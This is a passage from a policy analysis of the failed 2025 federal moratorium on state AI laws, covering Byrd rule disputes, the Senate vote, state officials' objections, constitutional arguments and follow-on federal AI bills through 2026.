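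The Center for American Progress went further, arguing that states could be at risk even if they refused the new money. It said every state would have to certify in its regular BEAD reports that it complied with the pause, and the department could withhold approval of the state's plans until it did. Bullock and Arnold saw a narrower danger for those states. If the department took back their money for some other reason, such as wasteful spending, it could award that money again only to states that complied. Their reading fits the wording better, but it still contradicts Cruz's claim that the original money was safe.

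This mattered for the Byrd rule because distributing new grants does not require a threat to take back old ones. According to the Center for American Progress, Bloomberg reported on 26 June that MacDonough had told Cruz the text might break the rule after all and had advised a rewrite. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, reported that she advised that the provision could affect only the new $500 million.

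Senate Republicans released a rewrite the next day. The Center for American Progress thought it fixed nearly all of the BEAD problems. According to an update to *Two Byrd Rule Problems With the AI Moratorium* (Arnold and Bullock, 2025), the problem remained in the text as of the afternoon of 30 June. Cantwell and Cruz were still arguing about it that day (Neenan, 2025, *Cruz, Cantwell Still at Odds on AI Moratorium and BEAD Funding*).

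Arnold and Bullock also raised an objection that MacDonough had apparently not ruled on. The Senate version barred states receiving the money from enforcing their AI laws, and it did not make losing the money the only penalty. Courts have let companies sue under similar wording in the Airline Deregulation Act of 1978. An AI company could therefore probably have asked a court to block a state law, even if the Commerce Department chose not to act against the state.

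A promise not to enforce AI laws can be a condition of a grant, but Arnold and Bullock argued that a company's right to sue can't be, because the company has no part in the grant and its lawsuit doesn't affect who gets the money. The objection is persuasive and weakens the comparison with the 2015 penalty. If companies could enforce the ban, a state that had taken the money could no longer break its promise and just repay it. As an easy fix, Arnold and Bullock suggested making the loss of the new money the only penalty.

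### The five-year compromise and the 99 to 1 vote

Cruz also had to keep the provision in the bill during votes on amendments, when a simple majority could remove it. If all 47 members of the Democratic caucus voted to remove it, they would need four of the 53 Republicans, because a tie would defeat the amendment. Inside Global Tech named three Republican senators who had opposed the provision or raised concerns: Josh Hawley of Missouri, Ron Johnson of Wisconsin and Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee. Because the margin was so close, Cruz had reason to negotiate with Blackburn for her vote.

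Blackburn wanted to protect state laws on child sexual abuse material and on recording artists' voices, such as Tennessee's ELVIS Act. On 29 June she and Cruz agreed on a compromise that shortened the pause from ten years to five and let states keep enforcing several kinds of law, including those on child sexual abuse material, children's online safety, and people's names, voices and likenesses.

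But the exempted laws could not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI. That evening, Arnold and Bullock (2025), in *The AI Moratorium*, concluded that the compromise probably failed to protect the laws Blackburn cared about. They expected the ELVIS Act's burden to fall almost entirely on AI companies, which would make it disproportionate. A comma separated the condition from the list of exempted laws, which suggests that it applied to every item. Cruz's side could have argued that it applied only to the last item, the common law (law made by judges), but the common law is so general that it is the item least likely to burden AI disproportionately.

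Blackburn then turned against her own amendment. The Center for American Progress attributes this to her concerns about what the provision would do in practice. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it.

At least 52 of the Senate's 53 Republicans must have voted for removal. That margin probably overstates their opposition to preempting state AI laws, since supporters had little reason to defend a provision that was about to be removed. The vote left the Byrd rule questions open because senators removed the provision through an ordinary amendment rather than a point of order.

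## Objections from state attorneys general and legislators, and the replies

In the seven weeks before the Senate vote, state officials from both parties repeatedly asked Congress to drop the moratorium. Many objected to losing their own AI rules and getting nothing in return, though they did not oppose federal AI rules or every form of federal preemption.

### The letters of May and June 2025

The National Conference of State Legislatures (NCSL), a bipartisan organization that represents the legislatures, was the first to object. It wrote to the House Energy and Commerce Committee on 13 May, according to Privacy Daily, and announced the letter a day later. NCSL called the moratorium "an infringement on states' authority" and a violation of the Byrd rule, as quoted in IAPP's *Proposed federal moratorium on US state-level AI regulation passes House committee*. In *NCSL Opposes 10-Year Moratorium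 on State AI Legislation* (2025), it counted about 550 AI bills that year in at least 45 states and Puerto Rico, little more than half of Frazier and Thierer's count.

On 16 May, 40 attorneys general wrote to Congress. They came from 37 states, the District of Columbia, American Samoa and the US Virgin Islands. Two Democrats, Phil Weiser of Colorado and Charity Clark of Vermont, and two Republicans, Jonathan Skrmetti of Tennessee and John Formella of New Hampshire, led the letter. Attorneys general enforce their states' consumer protection laws, so they knew the subject well, but they were also defending their own powers.

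State attorneys general called the moratorium "sweeping and wholly destructive", according to StateScoop's *State lawmakers push back on federal proposal to limit AI regulation*. The Tennessee Attorney General's *TN Attorney General Co-Leads Bipartisan Letter to Congress Opposing Budget Amendment* (2025) listed the dangers that states were trying to address, including explicit material, election interference, and the deception and harassment of consumers. The signatories stressed that states had developed their laws over years, with advice from consumers and industry, and that AI would raise further problems nobody could yet foresee. They preferred a federal framework that the states would help enforce.

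The attorneys general were responding to the committee text, before the House added the exemption for criminal penalties. That exemption addressed part of their concern about explicit material but did not cover civil penalties, which attorneys general often rely on in consumer cases.

In the third letter, on 3 June, 260 state legislators urged the Senate to remove the moratorium. The signatories were 130 Republicans, 129 Democrats and one independent, with at least one from every state. Brandon Guffey, a Republican in the South Carolina House, and Liz Larson, a Democrat in the South Dakota Senate, led the effort. Several advocacy groups organized it, according to *Bipartisan lawmakers from 50 states tell Congress*, an article by one of them, the Transparency Coalition. The near-even party split was partly the organizers' doing. The letter shows that opposition crossed party lines, but its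 signatories were under 4% of the country's roughly 7,400 state legislators, so it doesn't show how most legislators felt.

Governors were divided. Jared Polis of Colorado, a Democrat, supported the moratorium a year after signing the Colorado AI Act, although a spokesman said he would prefer one lasting two to four years, as Hendrix reported. Polis disagreed with his state's attorney general. Seventeen Republican governors opposed the moratorium, according to a letter from House Democrats published by the Office of Rep. Doris Matsui (2025).

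### Removing state rules without federal ones

State officials most often objected that Congress would remove protections without replacing them. Skrmetti said that state and federal efforts combined had been "at best, barely enough to protect consumers from Big Tech". The legislators noted that Congress had gone years without acting on privacy and social media, and they saw no reason to expect better on AI.

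Federal law would still have applied to AI under the moratorium, so Skrmetti's office overstated the effect when it said AI would be left "entirely unregulated at any level". Frazier and Thierer listed examples, including federal anti-discrimination law and the rules of the agencies that oversee drugs, aviation and road safety. They also quoted Lina Khan, President Biden's Federal Trade Commission chair, as saying there is "no AI exemption from the laws on the books".

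Their broader reply was that existing state law already covers most of the harms people fear from AI. People injured or cheated by an AI product can often use the law on defective products, deceptive practices or civil rights. Frazier and Thierer cited the Massachusetts attorney general, who had advised in 2024 that the state's consumer protection, anti-discrimination and data security laws apply to AI as to anything else. Massachusetts also signed the letter of 16 May, which was consistent with that advice because the attorneys general doubted, with good reason given the wording of the House-passed text, that the moratorium would leave them free to use those laws.

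Even if the moratorium had clearly spared all general laws, a gap would have remained, because those laws mostly work after someone has been hurt. At a House hearing on 21 May 2025, members discussed a 14-year-old Florida boy who had died by suicide after interacting with a Character.AI chatbot. A federal judge had allowed a lawsuit against the company to proceed. The ruling supports Frazier and Thierer's claim that courts can deal with AI under existing law. But Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, drew the opposite lesson, saying that "prevention is the cure", according to the IAPP. Unlike most lawsuits, a law that requires safeguards in chatbots for children can apply before a death.

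General law also rarely gives people the information they need to use it, and on this point the states had the better argument. If a hiring program rejects an applicant because of her race, she has a claim under civil rights law, but she may never learn that a program was involved. New York City's audit and notice requirements were meant to fix that, but the moratorium would have suspended AI-specific rules of this kind.

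Some opponents were open to a compromise. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, helped organize the June letter. Its president, Brad Carson, saw "room for a debate" on preempting a targeted set of state laws if Congress passed a federal framework at the same time, according to MacKenzie's *State Lawmakers Urge Congress to Drop AI Law Preemption*.

### State experimentation and the cost of a patchwork

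State officials often call the states "laboratories of democracy", meaning one state can try a policy and others can copy it or learn from its mistakes. The 260 legislators argued the moratorium would freeze this process "at a time when experimentation is vital". They also thought states and cities could respond to new problems faster than Congress.

In *Testimony on Behalf of the National Conference of State Legislatures*, Tabin (2025) told a Vermont House committee that Congress should guarantee a strong baseline of rights and safety protections and let states add to it. The organization's members had unanimously adopted an AI resolution taking the same position in August 2024, months before the moratorium appeared in the budget bill.

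With a floor, companies would still face different requirements above it, which was the problem that worried the moratorium's supporters. Frazier and Thierer cited two pending bills on the safety of advanced AI, in New York and Illinois. Both would have required developers to file reports and undergo regular outside audits, but on different terms. They argued that a developer might manage two such laws, but the costs would add up, especially for startups. Americans for Prosperity (2026), which campaigns for limited government, later argued similarly that large firms may be able to absorb the costs of 50 sets of rules, but new firms can't.

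This is a serious argument, but Frazier and Thierer put no figure on the costs, which depend on how much the laws differ. One report could satisfy both New York and Illinois if they required the same audit, but a company might need two versions of its product if one state required it to keep data that another required it to delete. The argument is also much stronger for some laws than for others. A developer can't easily train a separate model for each state, so uniform rules for training make sense. A state's rules on its own agencies' use of AI, or on deepfakes of its candidates, divide the national market much less.

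Colorado Attorney General Phil Weiser, one of the moratorium's leading opponents, partly agreed that a patchwork of state AI laws was a problem. In a later letter to Congress (*Attorney General Phil Weiser letter to Congress RE*), he warned of "unnecessary and burdensome costs" and gave Colorado's own AI Act as an example. He favored improving bad state laws until Congress had something better to offer, and had asked Colorado's legislature to revise the act.

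Sean Heather of the US Chamber of Commerce told the May hearing that Europe "would never allow its member states" to regulate AI by themselves. But the European Union got uniform rules by passing its own AI law, so its example supports a single federal law at least as well as it supports a moratorium.

Representative Obernolte had a more political reason for stopping the states. At the same hearing he said that state legislators "feel a creative ownership over their frameworks" and blamed them for blocking a federal privacy law. He expected states to defend their AI laws against Congress in the same way if they had time to write them. The 260 legislators saw state privacy laws as a necessary response to Congress's failure to act, whereas Obernolte saw them as its cause. Both can be true, since a state that passes a law because Congress hasn't then has a reason to oppose a federal law that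 would replace it.

### Ten years

Ten years is a long time in AI. A moratorium that began in mid-2015 would have lasted until mid-2025, and for its last two and a half years it would have kept states from enforcing rules on ChatGPT and its rivals. The legislators similarly wrote that the coming decade would raise "some of the most important public policy questions of our time".

Obernolte saw the moratorium as a stopgap and had said in committee that nobody wanted it to last ten years. He had told an earlier hearing that there was "a limited amount of legislative runway" before the states got too far ahead. Congress could have ended the moratorium early by passing a national framework.

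The moratorium would have blocked the states for the full ten years even if Congress had done nothing. A minority of senators who liked it could have used the filibuster to keep it in place. It would also have made it harder to reach the usual bargain, in which companies accept federal rules in exchange for relief from state ones, because companies would already have had that relief.

A shorter term, like the two to four years Polis preferred, would have been closer to what Obernolte described. Companies would have had a reason to support a federal law, because state laws would soon have become enforceable again. But Congress can extend a short moratorium, as it did with the one on internet taxes.

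### The precedents

The internet tax moratorium that Cruz had praised, the Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998, originally ran for three years, not ten. Congress renewed it several times and made it permanent in 2016.

The Internet Tax Freedom Act stopped states and localities from taxing internet access and from imposing "multiple and discriminatory taxes on electronic commerce". They could still collect ordinary sales taxes, and states that already taxed internet access could at first continue. The AI moratorium would have suspended existing laws as well as new ones, and it covered far more than taxes. A closer parallel to the act would have been a short ban on new state rules that treat AI worse than other technology.

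In the law journal article *State Autonomy in AI Governance*, Hung (2026) contrasted the tax act's "coherent federal policy" with the void the AI moratorium would have left. Frazier and Thierer had pointed out that Congress didn't replace the forbidden internet taxes with federal ones either. They were right, and their example disproves any claim that Congress never preempts state law without a substitute. But leaving internet access untaxed reduces government revenue, while leaving AI systems that screen tenants or advise patients without rules harms the people affected by their errors.

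Frazier and Thierer's other main example was the Airline Deregulation Act of 1978, which stopped states from regulating the "rates, routes, or services" of airlines so that they couldn't bring back the controls Congress was removing. Here too Congress left a field largely to the market. But it had four decades of experience with the federal price and route controls it was ending, and it kept federal safety regulation, under which the Federal Aviation Administration continued to certify aircraft and pilots. AI had no comparable federal safety regulator in 2025.

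These precedents show that Congress can lawfully preempt state rules and leave a market mostly unregulated, but they are much weaker evidence that doing so for AI would have been wise.

### The constitutional objection

"Is it really constitutional to remove the states' rights to protect their own citizens?" Guffey asked in the Washington Post. Hung argued that it might not be. The Tenth Amendment reserves to the states, or to the people, the powers that the Constitution doesn't give to the federal government. The Supreme Court has derived from it a rule against "commandeering", which bars Congress from ordering states to carry out federal policy. In *New York v. United States* (1992), the Court held that Congress couldn't make states take ownership of radioactive waste if they failed to arrange for its disposal. In *Printz v. United States* (1997), it held that Congress couldn't make local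 police run background checks on gun buyers.

Hung conceded that the moratorium ordered no state to do anything of this kind. He argued that stopping states from governing in areas such as consumer protection and civil rights, without any federal alternative, has much the same practical effect as commandeering them. Parts of his account of the bill's text are unreliable, since he wrote of a "statutory silence on definitions" and an "absence of qualifiers" when the bill defined all three covered systems and included a rule of construction. But his constitutional argument doesn't depend on those mistakes.

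Frazier and Thierer disagreed, arguing that Congress's power over interstate commerce lets it remove a patchwork of state rules that interferes with a national market.

*Murphy v. NCAA* (2018), which Hung cited, helps both sides. The Supreme Court struck down a federal law that stopped states from authorizing sports betting, and it saw no meaningful difference between ordering a legislature to pass a law and forbidding it to pass one. That supports Hung's view that a prohibition can be commandeering too. But the Court also said that preemption is valid if Congress is using one of its constitutional powers and the federal law is best read as regulating private parties, not states.

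The Court used the Airline Deregulation Act as an example. The act is worded as an order to the states, but in effect it gives airlines a right to set fares and routes without state interference. The moratorium can be read the same way, as giving companies a right to develop and use AI free of state AI rules. Since the House-passed text covered only systems in interstate commerce, a court would very probably have upheld most of it.

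States would have had a better case against applying the moratorium to their own operations. For example, a federal law that stopped Maryland from enforcing rules about which AI systems its agencies may buy would look more like regulation of a state than of a private company. The federal government could answer that it was protecting the companies that sell to those agencies.

### How states answered later federal proposals

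In November 2025, members of Congress considered adding a new moratorium to the annual defense bill, which Congress almost always passes. On 25 November, 36 attorneys general signed a letter opposing the moratorium. New Hampshire, New York, North Carolina and Utah led the letter, according to the attorneys general's national association (NAAG, 2025). Attorneys general from 30 states signed both this letter and the one in May.

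Colorado was not among them, because Weiser wrote separately. He too opposed a broad moratorium, but he said an ideal federal framework would "in most areas" preempt state authority and let state attorneys general enforce the federal standards. This was the clearest offer of compromise from any leader of the May letter. Congress dropped the proposal from the defense bill.

On 11 December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and told agencies to withhold some federal funds from states whose AI laws were "burdensome". State lawmakers who said they strongly supported the administration's AI goals complained in a letter of 3 March 2026, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), that officials were pressing legislators in Utah and elsewhere to abandon AI safety bills. States kept legislating, though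 often more narrowly. *Trump tried to block state AI regulations, but some states are forging ahead* (Levy, 2026) reported that lawmakers had retreated from wide-ranging bills on bias and turned to chatbots for children, AI at work and the prevention of catastrophes.

The moratorium's supporters narrowed their request too. In January, the R Street Institute's *Coalition Letter Urging Federal Preemption of Certain AI State Laws and Regulations* (2026) asked for preemption of only "certain" AI laws for a "limited period" while Congress developed a national framework.

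In June 2026 Obernolte released a draft bill, the Great American AI Act, that addressed several objections to the House moratorium. His partner on the bill was Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat who had spoken against the moratorium in May 2025 and signed the House Democrats' letter that November. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte unveils bipartisan AI framework* (2026) described the bill as a discussion draft. Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* reported that it would stop states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models", and would require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks. The House moratorium had covered laws on the use of AI as well as its development, and it imposed no federal duties on developers.

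On 16 June, 203 state legislators from 42 states urged Congress to reject the draft's preemption. They included 104 Democrats, 98 Republicans and one independent, according to *203 Legislators Announce Opposition to Proposed AI Regulation Moratorium Policy* (Office of Senator Michael Moore, 2026). Moore, a Massachusetts Democrat, led the letter with Louis Blessing, an Ohio Republican, and Guffey and Larson signed again.

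The legislators complained in their letter that the draft would override state laws "without implementing a federal framework" (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026). That is unfair on catastrophic risk, where the draft does impose federal duties. The complaint is stronger for the other laws they named, on training with copyrighted works, discrimination and privacy, because those duties wouldn't replace them. The legislators also feared that companies would use a ban on laws about AI "development" to challenge laws about something else. For example, a state rule against discriminatory hiring software affects how developers build that software. The House moratorium had the same problem on a larger scale.

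Obernolte introduced a narrower bill in July, the FRONTIER Act, and Trahan was among its original cosponsors. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) described the bill as setting uniform national standards for the most advanced models, covering transparency, independent audits, incident reporting and catastrophic risk. By late September, Congress seemed unlikely to take significant action on AI before the midterm elections, according to News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026). In December, Smith (2026) concluded in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* that the Democrats' victory would not end the patchwork of state laws but could bring a federal standard.
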